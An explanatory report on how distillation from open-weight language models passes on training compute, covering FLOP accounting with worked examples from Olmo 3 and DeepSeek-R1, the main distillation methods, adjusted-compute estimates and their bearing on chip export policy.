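# Distillation from open-weight models and the training compute it passes on

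## Training compute, released weights and the question of what is passed on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Even for a mid-sized model, this takes about a thousand specialized chips several weeks. Anyone who downloads the finished weights can run or adapt the model without repeating that computation. They can also have it write answers and worked solutions, then train a different model on that text. This is called distillation, and the new model, or student, can gain abilities without its maker doing all the computation behind them. How much training compute a release passes on through its students, beyond what people get from using the released model directly, is an open question. The answer matters for export controls on chips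 and for whether to release models at all.

### Counting the arithmetic

A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Researchers measure it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP differs from operations per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise.

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, there is a simple rule of thumb:

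training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explained where the factor of six comes from. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

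Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a good worked example because its developers published nearly everything about it. The larger version is dense and has 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report a main training run of 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a million billion billion operations. Each of their chips (Nvidia H100s) got through 1,960 tokens a second, so a single chip would have needed about 89 years. The team used 512 chips for nine and a half days and then 1,024 chips for another 35. From the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model took about 56 days, which they price at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

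The rule is rough. Fuller formulas, such as the one in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), keep the factor of six but add terms for text length and vocabulary size. For three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12 to 20 percent higher than the simple one. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, so the rule should count only their active parameters. These refinements matter little when the models being compared differ tenfold or a hundredfold in training compute. A more serious problem is that the rule omits everything outside the final run. Ettinger and colleagues ran several of the later stages many times to find good settings, and a count of pretraining tokens does not include that compute.

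Counting the operations used in training is useful because more of them have tended to produce better models, and predictably so. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that it falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate the improvement from a large run before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) corrected that advice, concluding that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. A developer with four times the compute should therefore double both the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it.

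Pretraining compute is less closely linked to a model's abilities than to its loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected test scores for some 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only about 2 percent of models at that level beat. This ceiling rises with compute and then flattens. At 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the scale of Olmo 3, it is 83 percent on an instruction-following test and 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. On four of their six tests, a ceiling fitted to older models also described newer ones well. In mathematics, the ceiling at a given level of compute kept rising, which could be due to better training recipes or to training text from stronger models.

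Olmo 3's developers report that its final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 93.8 percent on the instruction-following test, well above the estimated ceiling of 83 percent. This suggests that the ceilings should not be read too strictly, although the two teams may not have run the test in the same way.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most compute. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, adjusting the weights so that it predicts each token better. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Developers often end pretraining with shorter stages on more selective data. The Olmo team ran two parallel midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, and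 then a run of 100 billion tokens on long documents. By the rule of six, the three runs together add about 5 percent to the compute of the main run.

Fine-tuning continues the training of existing weights on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with good responses, and the model learns to respond in the same way. In preference tuning, the developer supplies pairs of responses, one better than the other, and trains the model toward the better one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gathers figures for SmolLM3, a small open model, which was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens up to the end of midtraining and 37.5 billion afterwards, about a third of one percent as many. Fine-tuning is also the stage that most often involves other models. The Olmo team's fine-tuning data includes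 synthetic examples with long reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. These examples were written by models whose training had already been paid for.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a problem many times, an automatic check scores each attempt (for example, on whether the program runs or the answer is right), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Each token takes more compute than in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write an attempt, another to check it against a reference copy of the model, and a full training step for the update, or about 10 FLOP per parameter per token (2 + 2 + 6). The total can be substantial. After the first release of Olmo 3, its developers continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, using about 12 percent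 as many chip-hours as the main pretraining run.

### What a release hands over

An open-weight release is a set of files. The Olmo team trained its 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, and in that format the weights take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. They hold the result of about 10²⁴ operations. Embodied compute is the training compute whose result is stored in a model's weights. Someone who downloads the files gets that result without owning, renting or even having legal access to the chips that produced it.

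A January 2025 US rule also used training compute as a proxy for a model's performance and required a license to export the closed models trained with the most compute, but not open-weight models, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule is now defunct, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

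The recipient of embodied compute holds the result of a training run and cannot reuse the operations for something else. The 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Olmo 3, for example, cannot be redirected to a model of a different size or a model of protein structures. Copying doesn't use up the result, so a thousand people can download the same model, but it would be misleading to count their copies as a thousand separate training runs.

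Open weights do not necessarily come with the training data or with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Olmo 3 is unusual because its developers also published the data, the code and the intermediate versions. With most open-weight models, the recipient gets the finished model and has to guess at parts of how it was made.

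Both sides of the debate over open release accept that publishing weights cannot be undone. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter with well over a hundred signatories that defends open release, concedes that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Direct use means running the released model or fine-tuning its weights. Running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since only the forward pass is needed, so each token of text from the larger Olmo 3 takes about 64 billion operations. A company can run the model on its own machines or pay a host. Any firm with servers can host a public model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of the computing. Fine-tuning takes more compute per token,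 but far less in total than the original training. A hospital that fine-tuned the same model on a billion tokens of its own records would use about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the main pretraining run, and the result would still be Olmo 3 with slightly changed weights.

### The question

A model performs the same computation whether it is answering a customer or writing training data, and only the later use of the text differs. If a developer trains a second model on that text, some of what the first model gained from its training compute may pass to the second, even though the second model's weights were not copied from the first. The second model can have a different size and design, and its developer may have used a great deal of their own compute on it.

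So the question is this. When a released model also teaches other models, does the release pass on more compute than direct use does?

A student distilled from an open-weight model arguably adds something only where it offers what the teacher's own weights do not. It might be cheaper to run, for instance, or end up stronger than its teacher because its developer had plenty of compute to add. Suppose ten developers each use the outputs of a teacher with 10²⁴ FLOP of embodied compute to bring a weaker model up to its level. This can look like the equivalent of ten large training runs without the compute they would have required, but each developer could have downloaded the teacher and had its abilities the same afternoon.

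How much compute distillation passes on depends largely on whether the student is compared with a world without the release or with one in which everybody has the weights but nobody trains on the outputs. It also depends on how good students actually get. No log records how much compute a student inherited, so analysts have to infer it from the student's abilities. They do this by estimating its adjusted compute, the amount that training from scratch would have needed to reach the same level.

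The answer matters to people who want to limit access to AI chips, because their policy assumes that a country or company without enough chips cannot build the strongest models, and distillation weakens that assumption. In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called distillation "much more compute-efficient" than training from scratch and said that it lets Chinese developers partly evade chip bans and come within a few months of the American frontier, though not overtake it. He was objecting to the mass copying of outputs from closed models, and he considers open weights much less relevant. But the owner of a closed model can at least shut down an account, which is no longer possible once a model has been widely downloaded. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that Anthropic spent over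 ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also offers an admittedly weak guess that training on frontier models' outputs shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. If distilling from open models gives a comparable boost, every strong release loosens chip limits for developers who are behind, and download counts would not show this. If distillation gives those developers no more than they would get from the released weights themselves, then only the release of the weights loosens the limits.

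The July letter presents it as a benefit of open release that startups and universities can build on advanced models without training one from scratch, and it asks policymakers not to confuse distillation, which it treats as an ordinary technique, with misappropriation. If distillation passes on a lot of training compute, that benefit would be larger, but critics could also argue that anyone judging the risks of a release should consider the models it will help to train as well as the model itself. If distillation passes on little, that argument would be weaker, and the leading American labs might be less reluctant to release their models. According to the Manhattan Institute, they keep even their older models closed partly for fear of distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks that nobody yet knows enough about how much distillation contributes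 to justify sweeping restrictions. He wants the US government's AI testing center to find out and, among other things, to check whether the open-weight models already in circulation can provide the same uplift.

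## How a released model teaches another

Sokhansanj's question of how much distillation contributes is hard to answer partly because "distillation" covers several procedures. Depending on the procedure, the student may receive a full list of probabilities, a piece of text or a single score from the teacher.

### From small networks to a broad term

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), whose experiments used image and speech recognizers. The average of many networks' predictions is usually more accurate than the predictions of any one of them, but running them all for every user takes too much computing. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained a single network to reproduce the average, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

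Hinton and colleagues treated a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second network can learn without receiving any of the first network's parameters. They thought distillation had been held back because people tend to identify what a network knows with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network of another shape could have the same knowledge.

A test on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues shows how much a model can learn this way. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's probabilities cut its errors to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned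 about 3s from the probability the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

Distillation is training a student model on signals that another model, the teacher, produces. This definition also covers the newer uses of the word that Sokhansanj describes: training on a stronger model's written answers or reasoning traces, and using a stronger model as a judge.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

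At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Ordinary pretraining trains the model to predict the one token that actually comes next, while the original form of distillation trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. The developer runs both models over the same text, compares their probabilities at each position and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

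Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss at one position, which in simpler notation is

L = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × ln p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The temperature τ divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens count for more, and the factor τ² keeps the strength of the training signal roughly constant when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 on digits, where the teacher was so confident that most of the useful information lay in tiny probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues found that a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, gave the best language models. Developers can also blend this loss with the ordinary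 next-token loss in any proportion.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into her" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The last two columns below show the direction and relative size of the change training makes to each of the student's raw scores at a temperature of 1. Each value is the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Change when the target is the teacher's list | Change when the target is "tea" alone |
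|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| coffee | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| shoe | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.40 |

The loss is −(0.70 × ln 0.40 + 0.25 × ln 0.20 + 0.05 × ln 0.40), or about 1.09. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would still have a loss of 0.75, because the teacher spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. The remaining 0.34 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

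If the training text continues with "tea", ordinary training pushes "coffee" down along with "shoe". The teacher's list of probabilities pushes "coffee" up slightly because it is also a sensible continuation. The list therefore gives the student information about the entire vocabulary at each position. Hinton and colleagues noted that these targets also vary less from one example to the next, so a student can often learn from much less data.

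Running the teacher over the text takes compute too. Per parameter, a forward pass takes a third as much compute as training, so a teacher three times the student's size doubles the total compute. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini and Nvidia's Minitron among the model families for which pretraining with distillation worked better than ordinary pretraining. They also cite a study that found the opposite, and they note that researchers don't agree on why distillation works. A better teacher can produce a worse student if the gap between them is too wide.

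### Training on the teacher's written answers

The second form needs only text. A developer chooses prompts, such as competition mathematics problems or programming tasks, and has the teacher answer each one, often several times and with its reasoning trace. Where possible, the developer checks the answers against known solutions or runs the code. The developer then drops wrong, garbled or duplicate answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss.

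DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, made its R1-Distill models this way. It fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model, according to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

Here a token carries less information than in probability matching, because the student learns only which token the teacher picked. In the milk example, about 70 percent of the teacher's samples would continue with "tea", 25 percent with "coffee" and 5 percent with "shoe". Averaged over many samples, the student's scores change by +0.30, +0.05 and −0.35, as in the table. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes more generally that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities and leads to the same objective. But any one sample is noisy, so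 the student needs many to learn that "coffee" is reasonable and "shoe" is not.

Filtering the teacher's outputs changes what the student learns to imitate. If the teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of four and the developer keeps only the correct attempts, the student trains only on the teacher's successes and can become more reliable on such problems than the teacher was. Part of that gain comes from the answer key used to check the attempts, which contains information the teacher did not supply.

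Reasoning traces make this form of distillation much stronger. A bare answer to a mathematics problem may be two or three tokens long and doesn't show the student how to reach it. A trace of several thousand tokens includes the steps that led to the answer, along with the false starts and checks, and the student trains on every token.

The main weakness of training on the teacher's text is that the student sees only situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, its training data does not cover what comes next, and one error leads to another. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as a reason to train on the student's own text instead. Thinking Machines Lab also points to earlier findings that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence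 without its accuracy.

### Writing the pretraining text

A teacher can also supply training text much earlier, while the student is still learning to predict text. In rewriting, the developer gives the teacher an existing document, such as a messy web page, and asks for a clearer version or a set of questions and answers based on it. In generation, the teacher gets only a topic or a short seed text and writes the whole document. The student then pretrains on the teacher's text, usually mixed with text written by people, using the ordinary loss.

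A token in a rewritten page carries the same kind of signal as a token in a teacher's answer, but less of its content comes from the teacher. The facts in a rewritten page come mostly from the original author, and the teacher adds order, explanation and perhaps some missing steps. In a generated page, nearly everything comes from what the teacher learned in training, including its mistakes. Developers usually have no reference answers for checking either kind of page, so they depend on automatic filters.

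Even at the scale of pretraining, generating the text takes little compute compared with training the teacher. Generating a trillion tokens with a teacher the size of the larger Olmo 3 would take about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 6 percent of that model's main pretraining run. *nemotron 3 ultra mopd*, a third-party reconstruction of how Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, describes the model's 20 trillion tokens of pretraining text as heavy on synthetic data across web, code, mathematics and legal material.

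Some of this transfer may be accidental. Web pages increasingly contain text by language models, so a developer who trains on web data also trains on those models' outputs without having chosen a teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality that can follow from training on too much machine-written text. Accidental transfer fits the definition of distillation, but nobody can confidently attribute it to a particular release.

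### Grading the student's own text

On-policy distillation trains the student on text that it generates itself and the teacher grades. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a model's "policy" is its way of choosing what to do next. The student answers a prompt, and the developer records the probability the student gave to each token it generated. The teacher then processes the answer in a single forward pass, without generating any text, and computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens. The difference between the two probabilities becomes the token's grade, and training makes tokens with good grades more likely.

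The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence:

D(student ‖ teacher) = average of [ln p_S(x) − ln p_T(x)], over tokens x that the student writes

It is the average, over the tokens the student writes, of the log of the ratio between the student's probability and the teacher's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. In the milk example, the student gives "shoe" a 40 percent chance and the teacher gives it 5 percent, so writing it brings a penalty of ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08. Writing "tea" gives −0.56 and writing "coffee" gives −0.22, which are rewards because the teacher gives these tokens a higher probability than the student does. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, the total is 0.56.

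Forward KL, the measure behind probability matching, averages over the teacher's probabilities instead. It penalizes a student for missing tokens the teacher might write, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing tokens the teacher would not. The difference matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 49 percent to each of two good tokens and 2 percent to a bad one, and the student can produce only two distributions. One gives a third to each token, and the other gives 90 percent to one good token and 5 percent to each of the others. Forward KL is lower for the even distribution (0.32 against 0.80), even though it produces the bad token a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the lopsided one (0.48 against 0.68), which rarely produces the bad token but gives little probability to one of the good ones. For this reason, *MiniLLM* (2023) adopted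 reverse KL to distill language models.

The loss in variety can hurt later reinforcement learning, which depends on the model trying different approaches. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), reverse KL gave better students when training ended with distillation. But in one comparison, a student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45 percent to about 36 percent on a mathematics test during reinforcement learning, while a student trained with forward KL rose from about 40 percent to about 45.

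Whether the student or the teacher writes the training text is a separate choice from the direction of the KL divergence. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tried forward KL, reverse KL and mixtures of the two on text written by students, and found that the best choice depended on the task. Their students had between 77 million and 800 million parameters, and their teacher had about 3 billion. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarization as they did with the usual distillation methods, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning.

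Thinking Machines Lab uses a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan to show why a grade on every token is useful. The right answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. A reinforcement learning reward would have marked the whole attempt as a failure. The much larger teacher's penalties identified where the reasoning went wrong. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases and did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed from everything before it.

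The post also explains this in terms of information. A reward at the end of an attempt provides a fixed number of bits, however long the attempt, while grades on N tokens can provide an amount that grows with N. The student can also learn from an unfinished attempt. In reinforcement learning, most of the compute goes into searching, since the model has to stumble on a good strategy before training can reinforce it. A teacher that already has the strategy spares the student this search, which the company estimates can reduce the compute at least several-fold.

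Both models would have written many of the tokens in an answer anyway, and grading those teaches almost nothing, so the student gains less than the number of graded tokens suggests. The grades also reward similarity to the teacher even where the teacher is wrong, whereas a reward based on a real check, such as whether a program runs, can push a model past any available teacher. The student also needs some ability to begin with, because the teacher can grade only what the student writes, so developers usually fine-tune the student on written answers first.

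Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's list to use. The *Motif 3* (2026) team took a single number from the teacher for each token the student wrote. DeepSeek's researchers consider that approach efficient but noisy and often unstable, so they compare the full lists. Storing about 128,000 numbers per token for each of many teachers would be impractical, so they save the teacher's last internal state, which is 7,168 numbers in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and rebuild the list from it when they need it. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a small model that reads documents, describes an intermediate method that compares teacher and student on several likely tokens at each position. The team found that this worked better than grading only the token written, and they suggest that a small student may benefit from seeing how the teacher ranks the alternatives.

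Another way to reduce the noise is to move the teacher's probabilities closer to the student's. For the second round of distillation in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia replaced the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20 percent teacher and 80 percent frozen student, which stops a few very bad tokens from dominating the training. In the milk example, the mixture would give "shoe" a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.05, and the penalty would fall from 2.08 to 0.19.

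### The teacher as judge

A teacher can also replace the automatic check in reinforcement learning, which is useful for essays, summaries and other work that no program can mark. The teacher compares each of the student's attempts with a reference answer or a list of criteria, then scores it.

The teacher gives each attempt one score, which applies to all its tokens. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3 bits, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens. The student learns which of its attempts the teacher preferred but gets no example of how the teacher would do the task. This passes on the teacher's ability to tell good work from bad, but the student's developer must supply all the compute to search for good attempts. If the teacher also writes out its criticisms and the student trains on them, the student learns more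 from each attempt, because the criticisms are teacher-written text.

The forms can be combined. Agarwal and colleagues trained students to maximize (1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the teacher, where α sets the balance between the two. Using a model's judgments as the reward, they reduced the student's false statements while improving its performance on the task.

The judge can be the model being trained. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek's researchers had the model score attempts against written criteria, and they trained its judging together with its answering. Because no outside model does any of the judging, this step passes nothing from one developer to another.

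### What counts as second-hand transfer

Second-hand transfer from a release means saving compute on a new model by training it on the released model's outputs rather than building on its weights. Knowing where the student's weights came from and who trained the teacher usually helps classify a case.

Fine-tuning released weights on one's own data is direct use. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama weights on reasoning traces from its own R1. The weights were direct use of Alibaba's and Meta's releases, while the traces were DeepSeek's reuse of its own work. If an outside company downloaded R1 and trained a different model on its traces, that would be second-hand transfer from R1, even though the training procedure could be the same.

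Pruning means deleting parts of a trained model, such as whole layers, to make it smaller. The smaller model performs worse at first, and developers often repair it by distilling the original model into it. When the original is a released model, the repaired model inherits from it through both the kept weights and the distillation. The kept weights already hold much of what the original learned, so it makes most sense to treat the whole procedure as direct use. Counting the original's training compute separately for the weights and the distillation would count the same training run twice.

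In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student. The oldest kind trains a new network to copy one with the same architecture, and the copy can outperform the original, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). Newer kinds give the teacher some advantage. Hugging Face describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, puts a hint into the prompt and trains the model to behave the same way without the hint. If a developer distills its own model this way, no other developer's compute is involved.

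Self-distillation can also start from a model that someone else released. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on internal company documents. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 percent, but its score on following instructions fell from 85 to 79 percent. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher to restore the lost behavior, and the two scores rose to 41 and 83 percent. The teacher's outputs improved the student, but they only restored what its weights had held when the company downloaded them, so this too is direct use.

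Merged specialists, which many leading developers adopted this year, are the hardest cases to classify. Training one model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then on code, then on other tasks tends to weaken the earlier skills. Developers instead train a specialist for each area and use on-policy distillation to combine them into a single student. Giving specialists a common origin is an old idea, as Hinton and colleagues started their image specialists from the weights of a general model. DeepSeek distilled more than ten teachers into DeepSeek-V4, entirely replacing the stage in which its previous model trained on mixed tasks. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia branched four specialists off a partly trained version of the student and gave 10 percent of the distillation to an anchor that kept the student near its starting point.

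Hugging Face observes that the teachers in such mergers are usually the same size as the student and share its base model. Each is better than the student in one area because the same developer gave it extra reinforcement learning. Merging them may save compute compared with other ways of combining the skills, but it is still one lab reusing its own work. An estimate of the merged model's training compute should include the reinforcement learning of all the specialist teachers. If the developer later releases the merged model, others who train on its outputs do receive second-hand transfer, part of it from specialists that the developer may never have released.

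Nemotron 3 Ultra shows that one model can belong in both categories. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* describes merging more than ten specialists into the final model, and NVIDIA's training guide, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, explains that an earlier version of the student served as the general teacher alongside them. In both cases, Nvidia was reusing its own training. But the third-party reconstruction also traces the data for an earlier fine-tuning stage to a group of outside models. To the extent that these were other developers' open-weight models, that stage introduced second-hand transfer, which carried through every later stage into the final weights.

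## How to measure the compute a teacher passes on

Estimating how much second-hand transfer a student received requires distinguishing three amounts of compute that people often confuse. Embodied compute is what the teacher's developer used to train the teacher. Teaching compute is what it takes to produce the teacher's signals and train the student on them. Spared compute is the extra amount the student's developer would have needed to reach the same level without a teacher.

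Teaching compute can be thousands of times smaller than embodied compute, but its size doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability the student gained. A student trained on few traces may have learned a lot because each trace was so informative, or it may have picked up little beyond the teacher's style. Only spared compute measures what the student gained, and nobody can observe it directly because it is the compute for a training run that never took place.

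### Adjusted compute and re-use efficiency

Matthew Barnett's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Epoch AI, 2023) gives a way to estimate how much compute developers save by using old models to train new ones. It defines a model's adjusted compute, A, as the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the same level of performance. C is the compute the developer actually used. If A/C is 1, the teacher saved no compute. If it is 3, the student performs like a model trained from scratch with three times as much compute. The spared compute is A − C.

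In simpler notation, Barnett's formula for a student that learns from a teacher's outputs is

A(student) = C(student) + α × A(teacher)

The re-use efficiency, α, is the share of the teacher's adjusted compute that carries over to the student, and it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a student is distilled from a teacher with an adjusted compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the student's developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP. If α is 0, the student's adjusted compute is 10²⁴ FLOP. If α is 0.25, it is 2 × 10²⁴ and A/C is 2. If α is 1, it is 5 × 10²⁴. The formula uses the teacher's adjusted compute, not its actual compute, because the teacher may itself have been distilled from another model.

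Barnett had little evidence about the value of α. He cites a 2018 experiment on kickstarting, in which a new reinforcement learning model first learns from an older model's outputs. The new model reached a baseline level in as few as a tenth of the usual training steps. If a student reaches its teacher's level with a tenth of the teacher's compute, the formula gives an α of 0.9. This value is a best case from a different kind of model. Barnett also notes that α may change with the scale of the models and with progress in algorithms.

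A single value of α can't be right for every student of the same teacher. With a fixed α, the formula implies that a tiny student with almost no compute of its own inherits as many FLOP as a large one. But among the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the smaller ones scored lower, as Epoch AI pointed out in a 2026 essay. An estimate of α therefore applies only to a particular teacher, student and training recipe.

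A student's adjusted compute also depends on the date of the comparison, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Barnett quotes an estimate for computer vision of about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, performance that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ the next, so the same student has a lower adjusted compute if the imaginary run from scratch uses newer methods. Barnett suggests either lowering α to allow for this or counting all compute in units that already include algorithmic progress.

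### What goes into the student's bill

Busbridge and colleagues give a formula for C when the student learns by matching the teacher's probabilities. With the usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass and 6 for training, it becomes

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they were trained on. The term 6 × N_S × D_S is the compute used to train the student. The term 2 × N_T × D_S is the compute the teacher uses to produce probabilities for the student's training tokens. The term 6 × N_T × D_T is the compute used to train the teacher. The factors a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's inference and training compute counts toward the student's total.

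Setting each factor to 0 or 1 gives four cases. Suppose a student with 7 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens, and its teacher, like the larger Olmo 3, has 32 billion parameters and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens.

| Case | Costs included | C (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Student training | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Teacher inference | Student training and teacher inference | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Teacher pretraining | Student training and teacher training | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
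| Teacher pretraining and inference | All three | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The student is the same in every row, but the largest compute total is almost 28 times the smallest. The teacher inference case applies to anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher, because another developer has already trained the model and the downloader only has to run it. The best case applies to people who train on traces that someone else has published, because they use no compute on the teacher.

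The teacher's training compute belongs in an estimate of all the compute that went into a student, but not in an estimate of how much a second developer had to use. Adding up the full totals for many students counts the teacher's training many times. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students avoids this, but each student's share then depends on how many students are eventually trained.

### The bill for distilling R1

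DeepSeek's R1-Distill models show how the sums work for written answers. The teacher writes each example once, including those that the developer later throws away, and the student may train on the kept examples several times. So the formula changes to

teaching compute ≈ 2 × N_T × tokens written + 6 × N_S × tokens kept × passes

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a dataset of 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. About 92 percent of those tokens are in mathematics and code examples. R1 has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, so writing the examples took about

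2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

and one pass over them by the student with 32 billion parameters took about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12,500 times the compute used to write the examples. That estimate looks reasonable, because DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six, before any reinforcement learning.

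Both teaching figures are too low. DeepSeek trained each student for two or three passes over the data, which raises the larger figure to between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The teacher also wrote more than 4.3 billion tokens, because DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt, kept only the correct ones and dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. If it kept one answer in four, generating them all took 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For some prompts, DeepSeek also ran another of its models to compare the answers with a reference, which added compute. Reading the prompts probably added little, because the mathematics questions in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data average 122 tokens, while a mathematics example in the distillation set averages about 6,100.

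The number of discarded answers is unknown, but the reported chip time sets an upper limit on it. Guo and colleagues report using 5,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time to create the data. An H800 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). At that speed, the chips would have done 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than 50 times the count for the kept examples but only about half a percent of R1's training compute. Chips run far below their top speed when generating text, so the real figure must be a good deal lower.

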